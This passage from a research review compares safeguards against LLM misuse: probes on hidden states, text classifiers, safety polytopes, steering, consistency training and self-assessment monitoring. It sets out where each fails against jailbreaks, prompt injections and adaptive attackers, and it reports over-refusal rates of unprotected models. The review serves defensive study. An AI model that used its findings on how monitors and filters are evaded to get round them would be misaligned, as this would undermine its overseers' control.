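| Harmful | 4.02 | 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 3.05 | 1.53 | 3.05 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe's low score on the opening incurs almost no penalty, because its score was high later. In the harmless exchange, the same scores incur a large penalty, because the high score would have stopped a good answer. This matches how a streaming filter is used, where a single alarm blocks the exchange whether or not it is harmful.

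The same weighting could in principle replace the copied labels in the safety polytope's training, but this would lose some of the early warning those labels provide.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people whose work was not in the training data. The probe did better than the small text classifier and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Removing the averaging, the weighting or some of the layers made it worse.

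The probe and the large text classifier also tended to make different mistakes, more so than two text classifiers did. The final system therefore keeps the probe's score when it escalates an exchange and combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −1 combine to give 1.2. A disguise that gets past the text classifier can still fail if it leaves clear traces in the hidden states. In the tests on earlier attacks, this combination worked better than either detector alone and better than two text classifiers together.

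### Long prompts and Google's probes for Gemini

At about the same time, Google DeepMind developed probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These requests are difficult to separate from legitimate work, because a security engineer who tests a company's defences asks many of the same questions as an attacker. The study covers probes that read prompts, not answers.

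Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Many simple probes average the scores of all tokens, so a harmful passage disappears in a long document. Taking the highest single score instead keeps the passage visible but makes the probe sensitive to stray tokens. Imagine a prompt of 10,000 tokens in which ordinary tokens score −1:

| What else is in the prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest single token | Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens |
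|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful passage of 20 tokens that each score 10 | −0.98 | 10 | 10 |
| One harmless token that scores 10 | −1.00 | 10 | 0.1 |

Only the last method tells the two prompts apart. Kramár and colleagues use a version of it, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, in which learned weights decide how much each of the ten tokens counts. They also propose a simpler design called MultiMax:

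$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h^{\top} y_j$$

The probe first uses a small neural network to turn the hidden state of each token j into a vector y_j. Each of the probe's H heads has its own direction v_h and takes the highest score any token reaches along it. The probe then adds up these maximum scores, which harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute. An earlier design, the attention probe, takes a weighted average over the whole prompt and raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

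Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts instead gave similar results at more than ten times the cost. They also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, and one of the designs it produced beat the older ones.

Google's best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when judging the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error measure gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Unlike the probe in Anthropic's cascade, Google's can either clear or flag a prompt on its own. It has two thresholds, and only prompts that score between them go to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either detector alone, though the error bars are wide.

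These results informed the probes that Google now uses in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the new designs solve only part of the problem. Jailbreaks and long conversations remain difficult, and the designs did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Other detectors that read hidden states also do worse on long prompts. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard, which stores the hidden states of 100 labelled prompts and compares each new prompt with its nearest neighbours. The test measured AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On prompts of up to 256 tokens, the hidden-state part of kNNGuard reached 0.777 with one small model and 0.706 with another. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, it fell to 0.587 and 0.521.

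The hidden-state filter did poorly on long prompts partly because hidden states drift as a text gets longer, so a long harmless prompt no longer resembles a short harmless one. Adding a separate set of long examples raised the average AUC on long prompts from 0.554 to 0.722, and reading the prompt in several places raised it further to 0.828. A separate text encoder that read only the first 256 tokens did well without these changes, because the harmful topic was visible throughout these prompts.

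This drift, like the "opposite day" conversations, could leave a learned safe region's boundary in the wrong place, and taking maxima or averages would not correct the error.

### Text or hidden states on unfamiliar data

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe and text classifiers on much the same data, and tested them on the kinds of attack that Anthropic expects. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how well probes work on data from a new source. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page for an AI agent to find.

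Researchers usually train a probe on some examples from every dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin instead left out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probe on that. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

The likely cause is that each dataset has its own style. Some contain only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. A simple classifier could identify the source dataset from the raw hidden states 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Removing the directions that identify datasets made the probe slightly worse, which suggests that they overlap with the directions that identify attacks.

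Fomin also compared the probe with filters that read text. Llama Guard detected 97.4% of the plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks. The probe detected 69.7% and 71.2%, which looks like a more balanced result. But at that setting the probe raised false alarms on 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for Llama Guard. A fairer comparison adjusts the probe's threshold until the false alarms match:

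| False alarms | Detector | Plainly harmful | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| 4.4% | Llama-3.1-8B, asked to judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

The probe still beats Llama Guard on jailbreaks, but its lead shrinks from 42 points to 27. When false alarms must be very rare, Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, finds more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. If each false alarm blocks an answer, a service with millions of harmless requests a day needs a low false-alarm rate, so the top rows of the table matter most for a filter that works alone. A cascade can use the probe at the higher false-alarm rates further down the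 table.

The bottom rows come closest to isolating the effect of reading hidden states, because the same model supplies the hidden states and acts as the judge. The probe and the judge perform nearly equally on jailbreaks. The judge does better on plainly harmful requests, while the probe does far better on indirect injections. The comparison is still uneven, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled attacks and the judge was given none. In a related test, adding three worked examples to the judge's prompt raised its detection of injections to 46%, compared with 68% for the probe at about the same rate of false alarms.

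Results also vary widely within categories. The probe's figure for plainly harmful requests combines 90.8% on one dataset with 42.8% on another. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one set of injections, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. These numbers are too inconsistent to show whether hidden states are generally better or worse than text. The results support using both, since their failures differ, and testing each on data from a source not used in its training.

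In Wu and Wei's scaling laws, probes needed far more labels for jailbreaks than for plain requests, which is another reason to expect uneven results.

### What fine-tuning does to a guard model

Text filters have hidden states of their own, and further training can disturb them. A hospital might, for example, fine-tune a guard model on medical conversations so that it copes better with medical language. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples of ordinary instructions and answers. They then measured how well the hidden states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their separation score divides the distance between the two groups' centres by the spread within the groups:

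| Guard model | Separation before | Separation after | Distance between centres before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 0.68 | 0.00 | 12.19 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 12.34 | 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 0.97 | 1.01 | 11.03 | 7.94 |

Granite Guardian lost its separation entirely. Hossain and colleagues argue that this happened because the model stores safety in very few directions, which training can easily overwrite. But the distance of exactly zero and the incoherent answers to all 20 test prompts could also mean that fine-tuning broke this small model altogether. WildGuard's centres moved closer together, but the spread shrank too, so its separation score rose slightly.

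The effect on behaviour is harder to judge. Hossain and colleagues searched the guards' answers to 20 harmful prompts for words of refusal. The share of refusals fell from 85% to zero for Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for Llama Guard. Guard models are meant to label prompts rather than refuse them, so these figures are weak evidence of how many harmful prompts each guard would still catch. In a larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks, the rate of harmful answers, as judged by Llama Guard, rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

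Hossain and colleagues also propose a repair that adds a penalty during fine-tuning when the hidden states of known safety examples move along the directions that matter most for separating harmful from harmless. With this penalty, Granite Guardian kept a refusal rate of 75%, and WildGuard's rate of harmful answers fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the guarded model can make a probe unreliable, just as it can a learned safe region. A separate text filter continues to work because it has its own weights.

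### The same boundary with a different response

A linear probe and a safe set with one facet are the same mathematical object. The probe raises an alarm when its score is above zero, which is the same as breaking a linear constraint:

$$w^{\top}h + b > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w^{\top}h > -b$$

The safe set is therefore the region where wᵀh ≤ −b. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, this is x ≤ 2, the constraint from the earlier examples. Setting the filter's threshold also sets the facet's threshold. If the filter raises the alarm only at an estimated 90% chance of harm, which corresponds to a score of about 2.2, the constraint loosens to x ≤ 4.2.

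Google's probes that use maxima can apply the same rule as a safety polytope. If a probe has one head and takes the highest score of any token, keeping that score below a limit keeps every token's score below it. The probe's small neural network takes the place of the polytope's concept encoder.

What separates the methods is the response. Suppose a token's hidden state is (3, 1), which breaks the constraint x ≤ 2:

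| Response | What the software does | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops the answer | The user loses a harmless answer |
| Escalate | Sends the exchange to a larger classifier | A little computing time |
| Correct | Moves the state to (2, 1) and lets the model continue | The wording or content may change |

A designer should therefore choose the boundary and the response together. Anthropic's probe can flag 5.5% of exchanges because a flag only leads to a closer look. Corrections happen token by token, so they can add up even if each one seems mild. If a boundary wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, independently of the others, about 18% of harmless 200-token answers would be corrected at least once, and users would have no way of knowing which ones.

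Anthropic's probe would be hard to use for correcting hidden states, because it reads all layers and averages over many tokens. To lower its score, the software would have to change the hidden states of tokens the model has already written, or change those of the current token much more to compensate. The safety polytope and BarrierSteer avoid this problem by reading one token at one layer, which leaves out some of the information that makes the probe accurate.

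### Letting the model judge its own conversation

A safeguard can also record a suspicious exchange without changing the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the software adds a short instruction that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

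A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning. Claude has just processed it, and the results for every token are still in memory (the KV cache), so only the instruction and the short assessment need new computation. Like a probe, this method reuses the model's internal work, but it uses a written question instead of a learned boundary.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model with detailed instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems, and a harmful conversation that both missed would not count as an error.

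A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives further details. Claude learned the task from assessments by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then from reinforcement learning. The added compute is below 2%. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again with 1% false positives. Detection still worked when Anthropic removed all examples of fraud or cyberattacks from the training data, and the rate for fraud stayed above 80%. A probe that knows only the categories in its training data would probably do worse.

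One risk of self-assessment is that the attacker's text is still in the model's context, so a prompt that misled the model once might do so again.

It is also a poor way to block attacks as they happen. According to 凤凰网, using it as a live filter lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker learns from each block which wording failed and can keep trying until something works. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background and groups the flags by customer every night, so people can review accounts with repeated serious violations. In one case, this revealed more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer. The review can lead to action against the account, but only after the model has answered.

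## Which safeguards hold against adversarial prompts?

A safeguard's score depends heavily on whether the test includes attackers who can learn from each failure. Such attackers kept getting past Claude's self-assessment. Learned constraints stop nearly all the prompts in a fixed set, but their results against adaptive attackers range from excellent to useless, sometimes for the same method on the same model. Anthropic's filters have held up well against people who attacked them for many hundreds of hours. These tests used different models, questions and scoring methods, so they don't show which approach is stronger.

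### What a test keeps from the safeguard

A fixed attack set consists of prompts prepared in advance. People write some of them, and software finds others by searching for text that makes the model produce harmful output. The software normally searches against the unprotected model, so the prompts it finds aren't designed to defeat a safeguard added later.

Researchers can make a fixed set of attacks a harder test by leaving some attack methods or harmful requests out of the training data. Leaving out attack methods tests whether the safeguard works against unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues trained the safety polytope on the three fixed attacks that worked best against each model and tested it on all the fixed attacks, but the same harmful requests could appear in both training and testing. Tran and colleagues left out requests instead. They trained BarrierSteer on 320 harmful behaviours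 and tested it on 80 others, but the training data included all nine kinds of fixed attack.

An adaptive attack searches against the protected model, so it can find prompts that the safeguard misses. Even a very low success rate per prompt gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. In red-teaming, people search for these failures with the developer's permission, often for a reward. They can invent strategies that no attack program contains, but they are expensive, and their skill varies from group to group.

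### The safety polytope's own results

Chen and colleagues report average attack success rates over nine attacks, eight fixed and one adaptive. The average fell from 12.92% to 0.26% on Llama2-7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% on Ministral-8B and from 27.57% to 11.81% on Qwen2-1.5B. Separating the adaptive attack from the others gives these results:

| Model | Eight fixed attacks, average | Adaptive attack |
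|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0% → 0.05% | 60% → 2% |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2% → 1.7% | 100% → 14% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% |

The polytope did very well against the fixed attacks on all three models, even though five of the eight kinds were missing from its training data. On Qwen2-1.5B it did nothing at all against the adaptive attack, which accounts for 11.1 of the 11.81 points in that model's average. (For Ministral-8B, the separate results average 3.0%, slightly below the published 3.25%.)

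The adaptive results are all at or very near multiples of 2%, so the test probably used about 50 requests. If so, the 2% on Llama2-7B is a single success, and the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

Chen and colleagues also used the polytope to reject outputs instead of correcting them, by replacing any flagged token with "Sorry". On Ministral-8B this stopped every adaptive attack, so the boundary seems to have detected the 14% of attacks that had succeeded against correction. On Qwen2-1.5B, 90% of the attacks still succeeded. Most of them probably never crossed the boundary, in which case a stronger correction would not have helped.

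The polytope's large advantage over an ordinary neural classifier also appears only against fixed attacks. Under adaptive attack, the classifier's corrections did slightly better than the polytope's on Llama2-7B and nearly as well on Ministral-8B, where 16% of the attacks succeeded. Neither method stopped any adaptive attacks on Qwen2-1.5B.

Another baseline, Response Check, is a simple output filter in which a language model checks the finished answer. It let through 3.1% of the fixed attacks on Llama2-7B, 6.9% on Ministral-8B and 19.7% on Qwen2-1.5B, so the polytope did better on every model. Under adaptive attack, the filter stopped every attack on Llama2-7B but almost none on the other two models. Response Check uses no classifier trained for the job, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the filters that AI companies use would perform.

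### A rerun on four models

Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer with the polytope and several other defences on the same four models. All methods that need training used the same labelled data, and all steering methods acted at layer 20. The comparison includes circuit breakers, which change the model's weights, but no text classifier.

Each cell gives the average success rate of nine fixed attacks, then that of the adaptive attack:

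| Safeguard | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19.5% / 70% | 51.2% / 74% | 6.1% / 72% | 23.9% / 62% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 12.9% / 66% | 20.3% / 74% | 3.2% / 2% | 9.1% / 40% |
| Circuit breakers | 9.9% / 56% | 30.2% / 66% | 6.7% / 68% | 23.9% / 49% |
| Fixed direction added | 19.0% / 62% | 51.3% / 78% | 6.5% / 70% | 19.1% / 58% |
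| Direction removed | 13.6% / 32% | 51.8% / 80% | 3.2% / 80% | 17.0% / 60% |
| Safety polytope | 8.0% / 67% | 23.9% / 70% | 6.9% / 76% | 5.4% / 63% |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0% / 53% | 0.8% / 20% | 1.3% / 1.6% | 0.7% / 25% |

All four models had already gone through safety training, so the top row shows how well that training works on its own. Llama2-7B refuses nearly all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeds on 72% of requests. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore poor evidence that a model is hard to break.

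BarrierSteer had the lowest rate in every column except one. On Gemma-2-9B, removing a fixed direction cut adaptive success to 32%, compared with 53% for BarrierSteer, but badly damaged the model's mathematics. On Llama2-7B, a few sentences reminding the model to behave responsibly did about as well as BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack. Chen and colleagues also measured a rate of 2% with such a reminder on that model. The reminder did little for Ministral-8B in either study, so it probably works on Llama2-7B because of how that model responds to safety instructions.

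Circuit breakers did worse here than the polytope on most of the fixed attacks but better on the adaptive one. Tran and colleagues trained them for only 150 steps on HarmBench data, and on Qwen2-1.5B that training had no measurable effect on the fixed attacks. Another group might get better results from circuit breakers, or from any other method in the table except the last, because researchers usually put more work into tuning their own method than competing ones.

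### Why do the polytope's results disagree?

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the polytope cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Llama2-7B from 60% to 2%. In Tran and colleagues' rerun, the rate went from 72% to 76%, a difference small enough to be noise. Tran and colleagues point to their stricter data split, which tests only on requests the polytope wasn't trained on. This could explain part of the gap between the two studies for fixed attacks. It is a weaker explanation for the adaptive attack, because Chen and colleagues took those test requests from JailbreakBench and trained on a different collection, though the two may overlap.

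The detailed results on Llama2-7B suggest that the rerun's polytope hardly ever intervened. On four of the nine fixed attacks, the average success rate was exactly the same with and without the polytope. One of these was the gradient-based search, whose success rate stayed at 22.5% in the rerun. Chen and colleagues' polytope had reduced it from 30% to 0.4%.

The mix of training examples may be responsible. Llama2-7B gives few harmful answers, and Tran and colleagues trained on its answers to all nine fixed attacks, so only 3.6% of their hidden states for this model were labeled unsafe. Chen and colleagues used only the three most successful attacks, which had worked about 18% of the time on average. With so many safe examples in Tran and colleagues' data, the facets may have settled too far out to catch many unsafe states. BarrierSteer's loss weights unsafe examples separately, which can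 compensate for the imbalance and would explain how it learned a useful boundary from the same data.

The correction settings differ too, but on Llama2-7B the rerun's setting should favour larger corrections, because it penalises moving the hidden state much less relative to violating a facet.

The attacks may not be equivalent. In the rerun, the adaptive attack searched for prompts while the steering was active. Chen and colleagues do not say whether theirs did the same or replayed prompts that had worked on the unprotected model. If it replayed prompts, the 2% is a result for a fixed attack. Chen and colleagues' attack also succeeded every time on unprotected Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, while the rerun's succeeded 74% and 62% of the time, respectively.

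Running the original polytope, with its original settings, against Tran and colleagues' attack would show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from training. For now, the polytope's strong result on fixed attacks looks dependable only for requests like those it was trained on, and no one has successfully replicated its adaptive result on Llama2-7B.

### How much does BarrierSteer's result depend on its strength?

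Tran and colleagues write that their main comparison uses a correction strength of 0.01. For three of the models, though, the results are identical to those that a separate experiment lists for a strength of 0.1. Only the Qwen2-1.5B results match 0.01. The difference matters a great deal under adaptive attack:

| Strength | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
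| None added | 70% | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| 0.001 | 66% | 74% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 61% | 19% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 20% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 67% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

At the stated strength of 0.01, BarrierSteer does not protect Gemma-2-9B and protects Ministral-8B only slightly. Higher strengths work much better on the three other models, but they can make a model refuse far more harmless questions. An operator has to choose the strength before any attack, so picking each model's best result after the test overstates the protection.

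On Gemma-2-9B, even the 53% may be due to chance. Its standard deviation across training runs is 23 percentage points, and every other strength gave between 64% and 73%. When Tran and colleagues ran a strength of 0.2 in another experiment with the same smoothing setting, the adaptive attack succeeded 54% of the time instead of 64%. The fixed attacks never succeeded at either 0.1 or 0.2, so Gemma-2-9B is the clearest case of a safeguard that stops every fixed attack but gives little or no protection against an adaptive one.

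Averages can also hide gaps left by individual runs. On Ministral-8B, one type of fixed attack succeeded 6.5% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.53. Those numbers fit four runs in which the trained boundary stopped the attack completely and one in which it let 32.5% of attempts through. Anyone who deploys such a safeguard uses only one trained boundary and should test that one.

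### Training against an attacker that learns

Shah and colleagues used a more flexible adaptive attacker. For each protected model, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write prompts that get past the defence. This attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time against unprotected reasoning models.

Activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model to match its hidden states on a disguised request to those on the plain one. A text-based version, BCT, trains the model to give the disguised request the same reasoning and answer as the plain one. For a harmful request, that answer is normally a refusal, so BCT is close to ordinary refusal fine-tuning. Both methods were tested on five models with identical pairs of prompts, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons between training on text and training on hidden states.

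Both methods did well against fixed jailbreaks. Under adaptive attack, ACT kept the success rate near zero on three of the five models, while BCT's protection weakened considerably on most of them. The two were about equal on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The test used about 100 harmful behaviours that were absent from training, but the training jailbreaks and the attacker's prompts were mostly rewordings of a request, so the results may not extend to attacks that use codes or very long conversations.

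Shah and colleagues also applied both methods to indirect prompt injections, the instructions hidden in outside text. Here GPT-OSS-20B gave opposite rankings depending on the test:

| Test on GPT-OSS-20B | BCT, attack success | ACT, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections from one benchmark | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| Adaptive attacker | 57.4% | 37.0% |

A developer who looked only at the fixed benchmark would choose BCT, which usually breaks more often than ACT. But BCT held up better on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, although it made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and neither method withstood adaptive injections on a small Gemma 4 model.

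ACT may get better results because it focuses on the model's state just before the answer, while training on text can teach a model to refuse only particular wordings. An attacker then has to find a prompt that changes that state in a way the training didn't cover. But like SafeDPO, ACT doesn't check anything once the model is in use.

### Steering, fine-tuning and text filters under the same attacks

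The most direct comparison across approaches concerns prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a fixed direction from the hidden states of every token in the text an AI agent receives from its tools, such as an email or a web page. The direction roughly represents "treat this as an instruction". CounterSteer has no learned safe region or detector, so an attacker can't evade it by making the text look harmless to a classifier.

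Russinovich, of Microsoft, tested five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed prompt injections in a set of simulated office tasks succeeded 48.3% of the time without a defence, 9.1% with CounterSteer, and 20.5% with Meta's text classifier Prompt Guard 2. Two stricter text classifiers lowered the rate to 3.4% and 1.1%, but with them the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

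An adaptive attacker then rewrote each injection up to six times, using feedback from the protected agent. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 73% on Qwen3-30B. CounterSteer lowered these rates to 17.5% and 18.8%. With Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier, the attacks succeeded nearly as often as with no defence. The classifier's moderate score on fixed injections had therefore come largely from recognising familiar wording.

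Most of the attacks that got past CounterSteer needed no rewriting. On GPT-OSS-20B, the initial versions succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 points. Many of the attacks that still succeeded involved tasks where the user told the agent to act on a document's contents, such as paying a bill that contained a false item. A direction that suppresses instructions can't help much in these cases because the harmful text is data.

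The improvement was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 37.7% to 30.7%. This small model completes few of the tasks even without an attack, which makes differences between defences harder to measure.

A more targeted search produced a clear win for fine-tuning. The attacker tried 24 wordings for each of 18 test cases in order to change a detail in an otherwise legitimate action, such as the recipient of a message:

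| Defence on GPT-OSS-20B | Cases in which some wording worked | Share of all attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

SecAlign fine-tunes the model with preference pairs so that it follows the user's instructions and ignores those in retrieved text. Its training data contained the same families of wording as the attack, which probably helped. CounterSteer halved the attacker's success rate per attempt but still failed in most cases, because the attacker needs only one wording that works. When the attacker instead tried to make the agent use a different tool, CounterSteer failed in only 3 of 18 cases and SecAlign in none.

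CounterSteer blocked nearly every attack in other tests. None of 2,052 replayed attacks from a public red-teaming contest succeeded, compared with 128 on the unprotected model. Even an attacker who had the exact steering direction and could use the model's gradients succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases. Gradient attacks can be powerful, but this one could only add a suffix to an existing injection, while the much simpler search over wordings could change the framing. An attacker with more information therefore doesn't always do better, and a single adaptive test can miss a simple attack that works.

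These results concern attacks that place instructions in outside data, not users' requests for harmful content. SecAlign is not refusal training, and CounterSteer uses a fixed direction rather than a safety polytope. The results still show that the ranking of text filters, fine-tuning and steering can change with the attacker, so a test with only one type of attack is a poor basis for choosing between them.

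### People against filters

Human red-teaming provides the best evidence for text filters. Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could get past Anthropic's classifiers and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of details. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many of those details as an answer from a model without safeguards. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a single attack strategy that produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

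Attackers found few such strategies, so the differences between systems are very uncertain. The intervals in this table are 95% intervals for the underlying rate, calculated as if every attempt were independent:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
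| Small text classifier, then a large one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then a large text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap. If the final system had the same underlying rate as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence that the final system is stronger than the text cascade is even weaker, because if the two were equally strong, one or none would turn up almost half the time.

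Pooling the three newer systems gives a somewhat clearer result, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. If nothing had improved, the newer systems would do at least this well about 4% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests because the attempts were not independent. Attackers made about 114 attempts per hour of work on the final system, so many of these attempts must have been small variations on the same idea.

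The rewards, the questions and the Claude models being guarded also changed between some of the trials, so the counts don't isolate the effect of a better classifier.

The most dangerous attacks got the model to answer all eight questions. Attackers found four of these against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the text cascade or the final system. In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, they found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours.

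But experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the text cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Participants' failure to find one in 569,000 attempts therefore reflected their skills and time as well as the filter's strength. The final system faced fewer attempts than the cascade, so a universal jailbreak may exist for it too, even though participants didn't find one. Their failure suggests that finding one would take a typical participant more than a few days, which may deter many people but not a well-funded group.

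The production filter's much lower rates are not directly comparable with the 20% or 50% in tests of learned constraints, because they measure different things. A red-team rate is the number of successful strategies divided by all prompts sent, including failures and early drafts. An adaptive attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually gets answered. In CounterSteer's results, for example, the same search worked on 30% of attempts but broke 72% of cases. The gap could be far wider with more attempts per case.

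Anthropic's probe was also tested on fixed attacks, which is closer to how learned constraints were tested. When the probe read every layer, about 1.4% of the roughly 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming got past it and produced harmful answers. Such figures don't show how well a probe stops attackers who adapt, and the new Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues designed did little to stop them.

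### Which approaches have faced the same attacks?

Each of these studies compares some safeguards on the same models and attacks, but they cover different parts of the field:

| Study | Learned safe region | Changes to the weights | Text filter | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Safety polytope | None | A language model's check of the answer | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks |
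| Tran and colleagues | Safety polytope and BarrierSteer | Circuit breakers | None | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks |
| Shah and colleagues | None | ACT and BCT | One, for injections on one model | Fixed and adaptive jailbreaks and injections |
| Russinovich | None, but a fixed steering direction | SecAlign | Several trained classifiers | Fixed and adaptive injections |
| Cunningham and colleagues | None, but a probe that detects | None | Several trained classifiers | Jailbreaks by people |

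None of the five papers compares a learned safe region, a dedicated refusal-training method and a trained text classifier on the same test. The polytope has been compared with a basic output filter, and BarrierSteer with circuit breakers, but neither has been compared with Anthropic's classifiers or tested against the human attackers who tried to break them. Those attackers also didn't try, under the same rules and rewards, a version of Claude with its refusal training but no filter, so we can't tell from the counts how many attacks the model would have refused by itself.

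The unprotected models in the jailbreak tests provide a baseline for refusal training, but mostly an old one. Llama2-7B dates from 2023, and the others in the two tests of learned safe regions are small models from 2024. Newer methods such as SafeDPO, deliberative alignment and safe completions may leave fewer or different attacks for a learned constraint to stop. Testing this would require adding a polytope or BarrierSteer to a model trained with one of these methods and letting the attacker search for attacks on the combination.

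## What does each safeguard cost in helpfulness?

A safeguard can make a model less helpful by causing it to refuse harmless requests, do permitted tasks worse, or write text that makes no sense. Each problem needs its own test, because a safeguard can do well on one test and badly on another.

A safeguard can make a model's answers worse without making it refuse more harmless questions, so an over-refusal test alone can miss the loss. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested ROSE, a safeguard that changes how a model chooses each token, on Qwen2.5-7B. With ROSE, the model fully answered 97% of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 95% without it. But on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the protected model's answers beat the original model's only 1% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality.

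### Refusals that come with the model

Much of the over-refusal in these experiments was there before anyone added a safeguard, presumably because of the models' earlier safety training. Tran and colleagues found that unprotected models refused between 20.4% (Ministral-8B) and 41.6% (Llama2-7B) of XSTest's 250 harmless questions. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B refused 2.8%, Llama-3.1-8B 7.6% and Gemma-2-9B 18%.

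Both groups tested Gemma-2-9B, but Tran and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 28%, ten points higher than Sheng and colleagues did. Both used the same questions, so the difference probably comes from the surrounding prompts or from the AI judge that decides what counts as a refusal. XSTest scores are therefore comparable only within a study. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B probably refuses far fewer harmless questions than Llama2-7B, because the gap between their scores is more than three times this difference.

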